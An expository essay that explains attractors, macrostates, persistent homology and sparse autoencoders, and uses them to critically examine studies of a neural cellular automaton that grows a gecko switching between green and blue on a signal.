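# Why the global behaviour of a learned dynamical system can be easier to explain than its local mechanisms

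## Learned dynamical systems and the scales at which they can be described

A dynamical system is anything whose next state follows from its present state by a fixed rule, such as a swinging pendulum or a weather simulation. In a learned dynamical system, a training procedure finds the rule by adjusting the parameters of a function, usually a neural network, until running it repeatedly produces the result its designers wanted. Examples include recurrent neural networks and neural cellular automata (NCAs), which are grids of cells that all run the same small trained network, each cell taking its inputs only from itself and its immediate neighbours. Researchers use NCAs as toy models of how a body grows from one cell, and have begun to apply them to medical images.

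One can describe such a system part by part or as a whole, and either description may be far easier to give than the other. In the Game of Life, the cellular automaton that John Conway devised in 1970, every cell is either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. That is the whole rule, but running it is often the only practical way to find out what a starting pattern becomes. One arrangement of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle.

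The global result of a trained NCA is easy to describe. For example, a green lizard grows from a single cell and then persists. The rule behind it consists of about 8,000 numbers, none of which a person chose. In Quanta Magazine's *Self-Assembly Gets Automated in Reverse of ‘Game of Life’*, Alexander Mordvintsev, the Google researcher who led the work on the first NCAs, says he deliberately works in reverse, starting from a desired pattern and letting training find a rule that produces it.

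Some of those 8,000 numbers may contribute little to the lizard. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020), Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon studied the smallest network of a standard type that can express Life's rule, which has 25 parameters. They trained such networks from random starting values on a million examples, and about 4.7% of the networks learned the rule. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that this was 3 runs out of 64, and that the success rate passed one half only when the networks were roughly three times the minimum size. Training needs more parameters than the computation itself does, so a network with 8,000 parameters may perform a computation that requires fewer.

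### States, rules and attractors

The state of a system is the full list of values that its update rule acts on. The update rule is the function f that turns one state into the next: x(t+1) = f(x(t)). For example, suppose the state is a single number and the rule replaces it with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the original sign. A system that starts at 4 goes to 2, then 1.41, then 1.19, and approaches 1. It approaches −1 if it starts at −4, and stays at 0 if it starts there.

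An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay close to. Here 1 and −1 are attractors. The number 0 is not, even though the rule leaves it unchanged, because even a tiny change moves the system towards 1 or −1. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system approaches it, so the basin of 1 is all positive numbers.

Attractors differ in what the state does once it has arrived.

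| Kind | Motion on the attractor | Example of the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | The state stays the same | A block in the Game of Life: four live cells in a square |
| Limit cycle | The state repeats after a fixed number of steps | A blinker in the Game of Life: a row of three live cells that turns upright and back |
| Torus (quasi-periodic motion) | Two or more rhythms combine and never come back exactly into step | Two clock hands whose speeds have an irrational ratio |
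| Chaotic attractor | The state never repeats, and tiny differences grow | The Lorenz system, three equations from the study of weather |

The block also illustrates a basin, because if any one of its four cells is deleted, the rule restores it on the next step. Life has limit cycles of every length, which *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* first proved in 2023.

For systems with continuous values, the standard test for chaos is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. Two states that start a tiny distance δ(0) apart will be about δ(0)·e^(λt) apart after time t. If λ is negative the gap closes, and if it is positive the system is chaotic. The Lorenz system has λ = 0.906, so a small error grows by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time.

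The kind of attractor is easy to misjudge by eye. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) trained three copies of a well-known NCA that grows a green gecko. They recorded every number in the grid and found that none of the three had settled at a fixed point. One moved in a cycle, and the other two probably moved on tori. The motion was so small that each finished gecko looked still.

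The terms microstate and macrostate describe this difference between a still picture and a changing list of numbers. A microstate is the complete state of every component at one moment. A macrostate is a summary that many microstates share, and a coarse-graining is the map that assigns a macrostate to each microstate. For a gas, the microstate lists the position and momentum of every molecule, while pressure and volume together give a macrostate. For an NCA, one coarse-graining keeps only the average colour of the grid.

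Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, treat a coarse-graining as a partition of the space of microstates into non-overlapping regions. Different measurements can produce the same partition. For an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, pressure and volume divide the space exactly as temperature and entropy do. Other measurements produce finer or coarser partitions, or ones whose boundaries do not match at all. The observer's interests and instruments determine the initial partition. Shalizi and Moore argue that the dynamics then constrain the choice, because a good macrostate should allow its own future to be predicted without going back to the microstate, a property called closure. They point out that closure alone is easy to achieve, since a system whose microstates all belong to one macrostate can always be correctly predicted to remain in it.

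### How a neural cellular automaton works

Mordvintsev and three colleagues introduced the design in the 2020 article *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*. Each cell holds a vector of 16 numbers, or channels. Three visible channels give the cell's red, green and blue colour, and a fourth, alpha, marks whether the cell belongs to the growing pattern. The other 12 are hidden channels with no assigned meaning, so training can put them to any use.

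Each step begins with what the literature calls perception, in which three 3×3 filters pass over every channel. Training does not change these filters. One copies the cell's own value. The other two are Sobel filters, which use weighted differences between neighbours to estimate how steeply the channel rises across and down the grid. With sixteen channels, this gives 48 numbers for each cell.

The 48 numbers then enter the shared network. Its first layer has 128 units and sets any negative result to zero; its second layer has 16 outputs, one for each channel. That makes 48 × 128 + 128 × 16 = 8,192 weights, plus a few biases. The outputs are changes to the cell's state, which the program adds to what was there before:

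x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + m_i(t) · f_θ(neighbourhood of cell i at time t)

Here θ stands for the trained parameters, and m_i(t) is either 1 or 0. In the original model, a coin flip sets m_i(t) separately for each cell at each step, so about half the cells change at a time and no global clock synchronizes them. These random updates are optional, and Kvalsund and Stovold switched them off because they complicate the mathematics of attractors.

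Last, the program sets all 16 channels of a cell to zero if no cell in its 3×3 neighbourhood has an alpha value above 0.1, so empty space stays empty until the pattern reaches it.

The gecko image measures 40×40 pixels. A margin of 16 cells on each side makes the grid 72×72, so a single microstate is a list of 72 × 72 × 16 = 82,944 numbers. Later models use the same scheme with different sizes. *On Growth and Form, and Function* (Hartl, Montero and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a 67×67 grid with 32 channels and about 12,416 parameters. Some versions also learn the filters.

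Training uses gradients to find such a rule, because there are too many candidates to try them all. *A New Kind of Network?* (Spitznagel and Keuper, 2026) calculates that a 3×3 neighbourhood allows 2^512 rules even with two states per cell. The program places one live seed cell on an empty grid and runs the automaton for a random number of steps, typically between 64 and 96. It then compares the visible channels with the target image and takes the mean squared difference as the loss. Backpropagation through time calculates how each weight contributed to the loss across all the steps, and the program adjusts the weights accordingly.

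The loss depends directly only on the visible channels, so the hidden channels influence it only through their later effect on the visible ones. Every cell uses the same weights at every step. A 96-step run on a 72×72 grid applies the same small network almost 500,000 times, so adjusting the weights to improve one cell at one step also changes the updates to all the other cells.

Mordvintsev and colleagues found that automata trained only from the seed could reach the target on time, but if they were left running, some patterns died out and others never stopped growing. This happened because the loss covered only the state when the target was due. To fix it, they kept a pool of 1,024 stored states, all of them seeds at first. Each round of training draws a batch from the pool and replaces the worst state in it with a fresh seed, so that the network does not lose the ability to grow the pattern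 from scratch. After the automaton has run and the network has been adjusted, the end states go back into the pool. A later round may then start from a lizard that is already hundreds of steps old, and the loss penalises any drift away from the target.

The pool pushes the target picture towards being an attractor. To widen its basin of attraction, Mordvintsev and colleagues also erased random circles from three of the eight states in each batch. This made the trained patterns much better at regrowing lost parts, even after kinds of damage not used in training.

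### What "local mechanism" can mean

The claim that an NCA's local mechanism is hard to explain can mean any of three things, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

An explanation of a neural cellular automaton (NCA) may be about its update function, the map from 48 inputs to 16 outputs. Anyone can print the function's weights, but we lack a shorter statement of what they compute. Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026), in *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, consider extracting the underlying equations from the trained network, call that "highly non-trivial", and choose to observe the system's behaviour instead. *Approximating velocity fields with planted point attractors via Neural-ODE for classification purposes* (2026) uses the name "dynamical interpretability" for a similar choice, explaining a trained system through its dynamics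 without necessarily working out what every neuron or parameter contributes. Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. If the hidden channels are shuffled and the weights rearranged to match, the automaton behaves exactly as before. For this reason, Hartl and colleagues expect two independently trained NCAs to have incompatible weights even if their dynamics are identical.

"Local mechanism" can also refer to the set of states that single cells visit. Each living cell at each step is then a point in a 16-dimensional space. Sato, Masumori and Ikegami (2026), in *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation*, measured the effective dimension of this cloud of points in 48 trained models. It was 2 to 3 at the start of growth and 3 to 6 by about step 100, whereas random points gave a value near 12, so the cells use only a small part of the space open to them. But how the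 channels grouped together differed between models trained on the same target with different random seeds, which makes it risky to infer a general mechanism from one trained network.

The most demanding meaning is a causal account of how the cells together produce the result: which signals travel where, and what would go wrong without them. A map of visited states does not provide one. Masumori, Sato and Ikegami (2026), in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance*, found that hidden channels keep fluctuating long after a lizard has finished growing, even with random updating turned off. To test whether these fluctuations do anything, they damaged the lizard and blocked small updates in cells beyond a certain distance from a chosen point, and recovery became significantly worse. This is causal evidence but far from a full account, because blocking all small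 updates removes a great deal at once. Their measurements of information flow between cells are weaker causal evidence, and they present these as descriptions of predictive structure, not as proof of transmission.

The Game of Life has an update function that fits on one line, and each cell has only two possible states, but explaining why a particular large pattern survives can still be hard.

### What "simple" can mean

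"Simple" often means that a system has few dimensions, so its states lie near a curve or surface that a few coordinates can describe. The number of dimensions depends on how they are counted. Kvalsund and Stovold used principal component analysis, which finds the straight directions along which data vary most, and asked how many were needed to cover 95% of the variation on each gecko's attractor. The answer was 2 for one gecko. For another it was 12 with the raw values and 35 after they rescaled every variable to the same spread. All three counts are far below the 25,600 numbers in the unpadded grid, but only the two-dimensional case is easy to plot and inspect by eye.

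It can also mean having few attractors, which is different from having few dimensions. The rule "move halfway to the nearest whole number" has one dimension but infinitely many attractors, while the 35-component gecko may have very few.

In a stricter sense, a process is simple if a short description of it still predicts its future. Shalizi and Moore make this exact by grouping together all past histories that lead to the same probabilities for the future, and they call each group a causal state. The statistical complexity of the process is the entropy of these causal states, which is the average amount of information about the past that the best possible prediction needs. A sequence that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 has two equally likely causal states, so its complexity is 1 bit. A series of fair coin tosses has one causal state and a complexity of 0 bits, because past tosses don't help predict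 future ones. Low complexity alone is therefore not evidence of a good explanation, which also depends on how much information the description gives about the future. This is 1 bit for the alternating sequence and 0 bits for the coin tosses.

The answer also depends on which variables one wants to predict. If a finished gecko's colours no longer change visibly, one can predict the picture without any information about the past, but to predict the hidden channels, one must at least know what point of its cycle the gecko has reached.

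## The behaviour of a trained automaton when the whole grid is one data point

Stovold and colleagues trained an automaton to form a gecko that changes colour when it receives a signal, and analysed it at two scales. In their macroscopic analysis, the state of the whole grid at one step is a single data point. In their microscopic analysis, each cell at one step is a data point. They found two attractors joined by a loop at the scale of the grid, but the results for individual cells were much messier.

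### The colour-changing gecko

Stovold (2023), in *Neural Cellular Automata Can Respond to Signals*, added a 17th channel to the model's usual 16. The network can read this channel but not write to it. The channel stays at 0 until the experimenter sets it to 1 in one cell for one step. After this signal, the gecko should change from green to blue or from blue to green.

Stovold trained the automaton on batches of 12 states from a stored pool, replacing the three worst in each batch with fresh seeds. Some states in each batch received the signal instead of being damaged, and their target was swapped for the gecko of the other colour. Other states received no signal and had to stay as they were.

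Early versions of the model turned from green to red and back to green, and then stopped responding to signals. The second green pattern looked like the first but behaved differently, so the two must have differed in ways the picture did not show. Stovold dealt with this by signalling the same pattern several times during training. The improved automaton kept switching in informal tests of up to 28 signals.

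This suggested that the signal moves the automaton between the same two attractors. However, the 28 successful switches could also have produced a series of look-alike geckos, each slightly different from the last. Stovold and colleagues therefore recorded a much longer run of the blue and green gecko, with 20,000 steps on a 60×60 grid and a signal every 150 steps at slightly varying positions around a central point. That makes about 133 signals, or 66 round trips. Each state is a list of 60 × 60 × 17 = 61,200 numbers, so the run is a sequence of 20,000 points in a 61,200-dimensional space.

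### Reducing a grid to two numbers

Nobody can look at such a space directly. Principal component analysis (PCA), which Kvalsund and Stovold used to count dimensions, can also make it visible by projecting every point onto a flat plane. The method first subtracts the average state, x̄. It then finds the direction v₁ in which the points spread out most, and after that the direction v₂ of greatest spread at right angles to v₁. The position of a state x in the plane is

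a = v₁ · (x − x̄), b = v₂ · (x − x̄)

For example, suppose the state were only two numbers, the amounts of green and blue, and it moved steadily from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both numbers change, but the states all lie on a straight line, so a single coordinate is enough to describe them.

Any difference at right angles to the plane disappears from the plot. Kvalsund and Stovold give the example of a hollow sphere, which becomes a filled disc when flattened because its front and back overlap. PCA can also create misleading patterns.

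An autoencoder is a neural network that does a similar job to PCA. One half, the encoder, compresses the 61,200 numbers into a short code, here just two numbers. The other half, the decoder, rebuilds the full state from that code. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the difference between the original and rebuilt states, so the code tends to capture whatever best distinguishes the states. If each half were a single linear layer, the autoencoder would find the same plane as PCA, but nonlinear layers let it follow a curved surface. Stovold and colleagues used a convolutional version, which applies the same small filters across the grid. Researchers call this ordinary kind of autoencoder dense, to distinguish it from sparse autoencoders, which have a large dictionary of features and use only a few at a time.

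In the resulting plots, each step of the run is one dot, coloured with the average colour of the grid at that step. The plots are useful for seeing the order in which the automaton passes through its states, but less reliable for judging how far apart two states are, because a nonlinear encoder can stretch some distances and shrink others.

### Counting loops and voids

Persistent homology avoids the flattening by working with the distances between points in the full space. For a given distance r, it links every pair of points no further apart than r, then fills in the triangle between any three points that are all linked to each other and the solid tetrahedron between any four. It then counts the separate pieces, the loops that the triangles don't fill, and the voids, which are hollows sealed on every side. It repeats this for larger and larger r.

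*Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) explains that each loop or void has a birth distance, at which it first appears, and a death distance, at which it fills in. The difference between them is its persistence. Researchers usually treat features with high persistence as part of the data's real shape and those with low persistence as noise.

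For example, twelve points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 are twelve separate pieces when r is below 0.52. At 0.52, each point links to its two neighbours and a loop appears. The loop lasts until r = 1.73, when points a third of the way round from each other link up and the triangles between them cover the hole. That range is wide enough for the loop to stand out clearly.

The counts have an exact definition, which Kemme and Agyingi (2025), in *Persistent Homology*, build up from simple pieces. For loops it is

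β₁ = dim ker ∂₁ − dim im ∂₂

The first term is the number of independent closed chains of links, and the second is the number of independent chains that form the boundaries of filled triangles. Four points at the corners of a square, linked only along the sides, have one closed chain and no filled triangles, so β₁ = 1 − 0 = 1. Once r is large enough to link the diagonals, there are three independent closed chains, all formed from the boundaries of filled triangles, so β₁ = 3 − 3 = 0.

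The numbers of pieces, loops and voids are called Betti numbers, and they identify some common shapes:

| Shape | Pieces (β₀) | Loops (β₁) | Voids (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two separate rings | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (hollow doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

One way to read the table is to imagine a closed piece of string lying on each shape. On a ring, string that goes all the way round cannot shrink to a point without leaving the ring, so there is one loop. On a sphere, any closed string can shrink to a point, so there are no loops, but the surface encloses a void. *Topological Data Analysis* also distinguishes the hole in a ring, which a string can surround, from the inside of a football, which only a surface can surround. A torus has two loops, one around the central hole and one around the tube, as *The analysis of topological structure in data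 using persistent homology* (2016) explains. String lying along one cannot slide into the position of the other. The space inside the tube is the void.

These counts ignore most of a shape's geometry. A ring with a tail has the same counts as a plain ring. This is convenient here because the path from the seed to the finished gecko is such a tail.

### A loop that forms during training

Stovold and colleagues compared versions of the automaton saved after 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 epochs, or rounds of training. The loss changes suddenly at around 3,500 to 4,000 epochs. In the autoencoder's plots for 1,000 and 2,000 epochs, the dots run from the seed to a green gecko and then to a blue one. By 4,000 epochs, they also run back from blue to green. Consistent with the plots, persistent homology finds no large loop in the two earlier versions and a single persistent loop in the two later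 ones.

The plots alone could not have shown whether the automaton returns to the same green gecko. If each round trip ended at a slightly different one, and the difference lay in a direction that the two-number code leaves out, the automaton's path would be a helix. It could still look like a circle in the plots, as a coiled spring does from one end. This is a realistic worry, because Stovold's early model came back to a green that no longer responded. Homology helps because it uses all 61,200 dimensions, and a stretched-out helix contains no loop. Stovold and colleagues take the persistent loop as confirmation that the gecko does return.

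How much this rules out depends on how tightly the spring is coiled. If a spring has a radius of 1 and each turn rises by 3, neighbouring turns are too far apart to create a loop at any value of r. If each turn rises by only 0.1, and the points are close enough together, neighbouring turns link up once r reaches about 0.1. The spring then behaves like the wall of a tube, and one loop persists until r is about 1.7. A single persistent loop therefore shows that successive green geckos are close together compared with the size of the loop, but not that they are identical.

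The loop is probably large. If 400 cells each change by 0.5 in two colour channels, for instance, the distance between the green and the blue gecko is √(400 × 2 × 0.25), or about 14. Kvalsund and Stovold found that heavy damage to a different gecko could lead to a second state that looked the same but was 0.6 away from the original. Homology could easily treat two states that close as one on a loop 14 units across.

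Data from the long run could provide a more direct check. Comparing the full state just before each signal with the state 300 steps earlier, when the gecko was last the same colour, would show whether the differences add up over the 66 round trips. Until someone reports this comparison, "the same green gecko" is best read as "the same to within a small fraction of the loop's width".

Failing to find a loop at 1,000 and 2,000 epochs is weaker evidence than finding one later, because persistent homology can overlook loops in high-dimensional data. Damrich and colleagues placed points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate, after which the true loop no longer stood out from spurious ones. The noise at each point had a typical length of 0.25 × √50, or about 1.8, which is larger than the circle's radius. In 61,200 dimensions,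 noise with a standard deviation of only 1/247 of the radius in each coordinate would typically be as long as the radius. The gecko data are unlikely to be that noisy, since the empty cells around the gecko stay at zero and add no noise. The autoencoder's plots also show no path back to green in the early versions, so the conclusion that those versions have no loop does not rest on homology alone.

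We should expect the automaton to trace a loop, although not everything that goes back and forth does so. A dimmer switch, for example, passes through the same levels on the way up as on the way down. The gecko's signal lasts for only one step. After that, every state on the way to blue must lie in the basin of attraction of the blue gecko, and every state on the way back must lie in the basin of the green one. Basins cannot overlap, so the two routes cannot share a state. (If cells update at random, the boundary between the basins is blurred, but the argument still roughly holds.) Any automaton that reliably switches both ways and returns in response to such brief signals must therefore trace some kind of loop. Homology also shows that the two routes are far enough apart for the loop to persist and that the return is fairly accurate, but it reveals little about how the cells change colour.

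### The damaged blue gecko that recovers as a green one

Stovold and colleagues also tested how the automaton responds to damage. At step 600, while the gecko was blue, they set the pixels in the middle of the image to 0 and then let the automaton run without further signals. The gecko regrew, but it turned green and stayed green until the end of the run.

A plot of the first two principal components revealed the mistake, since the path of recovery leaves the blue end of the loop and finishes at the green end. Persistent homology did not reveal it, because the path only added a tail to the loop, so there was still one persistent loop, as before the damage. A test that only counts loops can therefore pass even when the automaton has recovered to the wrong attractor.

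In terms of attractors, the damage moved the automaton from the blue gecko's basin of attraction into the green one's. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't explain what about the damaged gecko led to the green one. There are at least three possible explanations, and none has clear support yet.

- A seed always grows into a green gecko first. The empty area in the middle may regrow in the same way, and the green may then spread to the rest of the body. If so, a damaged green gecko should stay green.
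- In training, the signal took the place of damage. The main disturbance that a finished gecko experienced was a signal, and the correct response was to change colour. If the automaton treats damage as a kind of signal, a damaged green gecko should turn blue.
- Step 600 is a multiple of 150, so a signal may have been due at the moment of the damage. A gecko that had received signals at steps 150, 300 and 450 would have been blue, and a fourth signal would have turned it green even without any damage. If this is what happened, a blue gecko damaged halfway between two signals should stay blue.

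Damaging geckos of both colours, at different times between signals, would be a cheap way to tell these apart.

An earlier experiment by Stovold gives some reason to expect mistaken recoveries. One automaton learned to grow 16 versions of a green gecko, each with a different set of legs, and information in the seed determined which version grew. When Stovold removed legs from a finished gecko, it repaired itself within 40 to 50 steps, but often as a different version. Stovold concluded that the cells did not store which version they belonged to, and that the automaton relied on whatever shape was present. Colour may work similarly, but the blue and green gecko is a separate model and may store its colour differently.

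The result was different again when Stovold and colleagues damaged the gecko and kept sending a signal every 150 steps. The next signal arrived before the gecko had fully recovered, so the automaton changed course without having reached an attractor. Its path spiralled between green and blue, and persistent homology found several loops. When the gecko is undamaged and has enough time between signals, the automaton can be described very briefly: it has two states, and each signal switches it to the other one. Predicting what happens after damage also requires knowing how far the gecko has recovered.

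### How the field lines were computed

To explain why the damaged gecko turned green, Stovold and colleagues drew a map of how the automaton moves at different places in the PCA plane. For a point with coordinates a and b, the standard way to rebuild a full grid is

x̂ = x̄ + a·v₁ + b·v₂

They ran the automaton from these rebuilt grids for a few steps, projected the results back onto the plane and recorded the direction each point had moved. Joining these directions gives field lines, which lead to the green gecko in the upper part of the plane and to the blue one in the lower part. Stovold and colleagues conclude that the automaton will always end as the green gecko if a disturbance pushes its state upwards, and as the blue one if the disturbance pushes it downwards.

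We think "always" is too strong, because the automaton may never reach the rebuilt grids. The formula lets two coordinates vary and fixes the other 61,198 at their average values. A point midway between the two geckos, for example, may correspond to a gecko in which every cell is a mixture of green and blue, with its hidden channels averaged as well. The damaged gecko had a hole in the middle, which no mixture of two whole geckos has. It can still be projected onto the plane, but the field line at that point describes what happens to the rebuilt grid. The two grids share two coordinates and may differ in all the others, so they may develop differently. Projecting the result back also hides any movement out of the plane.

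The field lines agree with the one recovery that Stovold and colleagues describe in detail. A more convincing test would be to damage the gecko in many places and to different degrees, note where each damaged state falls in the plane, and count how often the field lines lead to the colour the gecko actually becomes.

### The role of the experimenter's signal

The gecko goes round the loop because the experimenter keeps sending signals, and each round takes 300 steps because the signals are 150 steps apart. Without signals, it stays near green or near blue, perhaps with movements too small to see, so the loop is not itself an attractor of the automaton.

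Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they find loops in recordings of brain activity. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* points out that these structures may come from a periodic input, such as the direction of an animal's head, or from the network itself. One way to tell is to check whether the structure persists without the input. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports a ring in the activity of head-direction cells in mice, both while they foraged awake and during REM sleep. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* reports a torus, also during both waking and sleep, in the activity of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around.

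The gecko's loop would probably fail this test, since the damaged gecko stayed green after the signals stopped. But the test could still help check the claim that there are two attractors, by starting the automaton from many different states, sending no signals, and seeing whether every run ends at one of the two geckos. The damaged gecko is one example of such a run.

Varying the signals would also help. An interval of 150 steps gives an undamaged gecko time to settle before the next change, so the long run mostly shows how the automaton responds when it starts close to an attractor. Signals at irregular intervals, or two in quick succession, would take it through other states. The spiral after damage suggests that the resulting trajectories could look quite different from a single loop. The signal's position also matters. In Stovold's tests, geckos generally took longer to respond to signals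 outside the region used in training, and did not respond if the signal was too far away.

The macroscopic results come from one trained gecko, saved at several points in its training. Kvalsund and Stovold's three green geckos differed only in the random starting values of their training, yet their attractors had visibly different shapes. Other copies of the colour-changing gecko would probably also have a green and a blue attractor, because of the training targets. There is less reason to expect them to recover from the same damage in the same colour, since the training rewarded the switch between colours and did not include damage.

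## The behaviour of the same automaton cell by cell

For their microscopic analysis, Stovold and colleagues used the same 20,000-step run of the blue and green gecko. They sampled one million of its 72 million cell states, leaving out dead cells, and trained a dense autoencoder to compress each state's 17 numbers to two. Each dot in the resulting plot has the colour of the cell it represents.

This plot has many clumps instead of two attractors joined by a loop. Stovold and colleagues interpret each clump as a local attractor, and suggest that a cell's neighbourhood determines which attractor the cell ends up in.

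### What the clumps are

A cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours as well as on itself, so a single cell isn't a dynamical system in its own right. Two cells with the same 17 numbers can change in different ways, and a cell has an attractor only relative to a given neighbourhood. The plot shows only which cell states are common. To test for an attractor, an experimenter could hold the eight neighbours fixed, nudge the cell and see whether it returns to its earlier state.

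Some states would be common simply because a finished gecko hardly changes between signals. A cell that settles 50 steps after a signal contributes about 100 nearly identical points before the next signal. The lizard that Masumori and colleagues studied has about 500 living cells. If the gecko has a similar number, and each cell has one resting state in the green gecko and another in the blue one, points will cluster in up to 1,000 places. Cells in similar parts of the body probably rest at similar values, which would merge many of these clusters. Much of the plot may therefore just show the resting states of different kinds of cell in the two finished geckos.

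The lizard data fit this reading. Most cells settled at almost constant values, while a few, mainly near edges and protrusions, fluctuated about 100 times as much. Maps of the average values looked different for each channel, so cells in different places had different resting states. After damage, individual cells left their usual paths and later returned. This recovery is closer to a test of attraction, but the neighbours were recovering at the same time, so we don't know whether a cell would return if its neighbours were held fixed.

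Kvalsund and Stovold suggest that it may be better to think of the global attractor as many coupled local attractors that have synchronised. If so, the clumps and the two whole-grid attractors would be two views of the same thing. This idea would be hard to work out one neighbourhood at a time, because each neighbour's state depends on its own neighbours. In the lizard, cell states were correlated over distances of up to about 20 pixels, although each cell takes input from only one pixel away in each direction.

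The plot also leaves out where each cell was and when. Randomly shuffling the living cells within every frame would turn the gecko into coloured noise but leave the plot's dots unchanged, so the plot cannot show how cells coordinate. The plot is not direct evidence about the update function either, whose equations Stovold and colleagues chose not to extract. The variety of states doesn't show how complicated the function is, because a simple function could take cells to many different states and a complicated one could take them all to the same state.

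### How a sparse autoencoder works

The dense autoencoder shows that there are clumps but not what distinguishes them. To find out, Stovold and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same kind of data. An SAE has many more numbers in its code than in its input, and a penalty keeps most of them at zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For a cell state x, the encoder and decoder compute

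z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the pattern of channel values that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

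Researchers developed this use of SAEs for language models. They suspected that these networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of neuron activations. If only a few concepts are present at a time, an SAE may be able to separate them. For a gecko, one might hope to find features such as "near the edge of the body", "part of a leg" or "about to turn blue", with only a few applying to each cell.

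The gecko's SAE had 1,088 features, 64 for each of the 17 channels. It reconstructed cell states with an error below 10⁻⁶, using only 5 to 8 active features per cell. About 90% of the features were dead, meaning they never or almost never became active. That left roughly 109 in use.

### What the feature counts can and cannot show

An SAE can produce many features from one property that varies continuously, so the roughly 109 features found in the gecko's cells, with 5 to 8 active in each cell, may not each be a separate property. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) demonstrates this with points on a circle. An angle is a single property, but an SAE with an L1 penalty can slightly reduce its loss by "tiling" the circle with many features, each active on a short arc.

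To see why, suppose the circle has radius 1 and every feature adds a pattern of length 1. If the only features point along the horizontal and vertical axes, the point at 45° needs an activation of 0.71 from each, so the sum in the penalty is 1.41. A feature that points at 45° needs an activation of only 1. A dedicated feature also lowers the sum at other angles between the axes, but by less. If the gecko's hidden channels vary gradually from head to tail, for example, several of its 109 features may be neighbouring stretches of one gradient.

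The share of dead features is also hard to interpret because it depends heavily on how the SAE was trained. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports up to 90% dead features in language-model SAEs without countermeasures, but only 7% in the largest one after two changes to training. Stovold and colleagues mention no countermeasures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists poor starting weights and an overly strong sparsity penalty among the causes of dead features. Another cause is that the features already in use may leave little for the others to improve.

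The data can also cause features to die. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares identical SAEs on two networks. Almost no features died on the language model GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. The paper attributes the difference to activations whose average lies far from zero. A feature that points away from this average receives a negative input every time, so the ReLU returns zero. It can revive only slowly, as the bias adjusts during training to absorb the offset.

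The gecko's cells may have this problem. The target value of alpha is 1 throughout the body, so nearly all living cells have a large positive value in that channel. A feature with a weight of −1 on alpha starts at about −1 on these cells and stays inactive until the other channels or a change in the bias makes up the difference. One could check this by subtracting the average cell state before training SAEs with dictionaries of 272, 544, 1,088 and 2,176 features. The number of features in use probably reflects something about the gecko if it stays near 109 at every size, and mostly reflects the SAE if it grows with the dictionary.

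A low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features either. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features so they could check what SAEs found. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. These percentages may not apply to the gecko's SAE, which reconstructs its data far more accurately and whose data have 17 dimensions instead of 100. But the bias towards common features matters for the gecko, because the event that makes it change colour is very rare.

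During the long run, the signal channel is 1 in only about 133 of the 72 million cell states. With 500 living cells per frame, that is about one living cell state in 75,000. An SAE that always reconstructed this channel as 0 would make a squared error of 1 each time the channel was 1, or an average of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ per channel. If the reported figure is a mean squared error per channel, an SAE could stay below 10⁻⁶ without ever reconstructing the signal.

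### From the cells back to the green-blue cycle

Stovold and colleagues then used the SAE to connect the two scales. For each frame, they

1. took every living cell and computed its 1,088 feature activations;
2. averaged each feature over all those cells, which gives one list of 1,088 numbers for the frame;
3. used PCA to reduce these lists to two numbers each, and plotted one dot per frame.

The dots trace a clean cycle, with the green gecko at one end and the blue gecko at the other, much like the cycle in the whole-grid plot. Stovold and colleagues call this non-trivial because the SAE had received only single cells as input. They think the result reconciles two pictures that had looked incompatible.

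However, averaging over the living cells is itself a coarse-graining, because it reduces the many points of a frame to one, as the macroscopic analysis did. The new plot uses sparse features instead of the dense codes in the earlier plot of clumps, and it also averages over the cells, which the earlier plot kept separate. The averaging alone may be enough to bring back the cycle.

A little algebra shows how much the averaging could do. Write z̄ for the average feature list of a frame. Because the decoder is linear, decoding the average gives the same result as decoding every cell and then averaging:

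W_dec·z̄ + b_dec = average of x̂ ≈ average of x

The averaged features therefore contain the averaged raw channels, up to the small reconstruction error. These channels include green and blue, whose average amounts training forced to differ between the two geckos, so any reasonable method would place the geckos far apart even if its features were meaningless.

The cycle also requires the route from green to blue to differ from the route back, and colour averages might not distinguish them. Suppose blue spreads from head to tail after one signal, and green spreads from head to tail after the next. Halfway through each change, half the cells are green and half are blue, so the average colour is the same although the pictures are different. The averages of the hidden channels may or may not distinguish the two routes.

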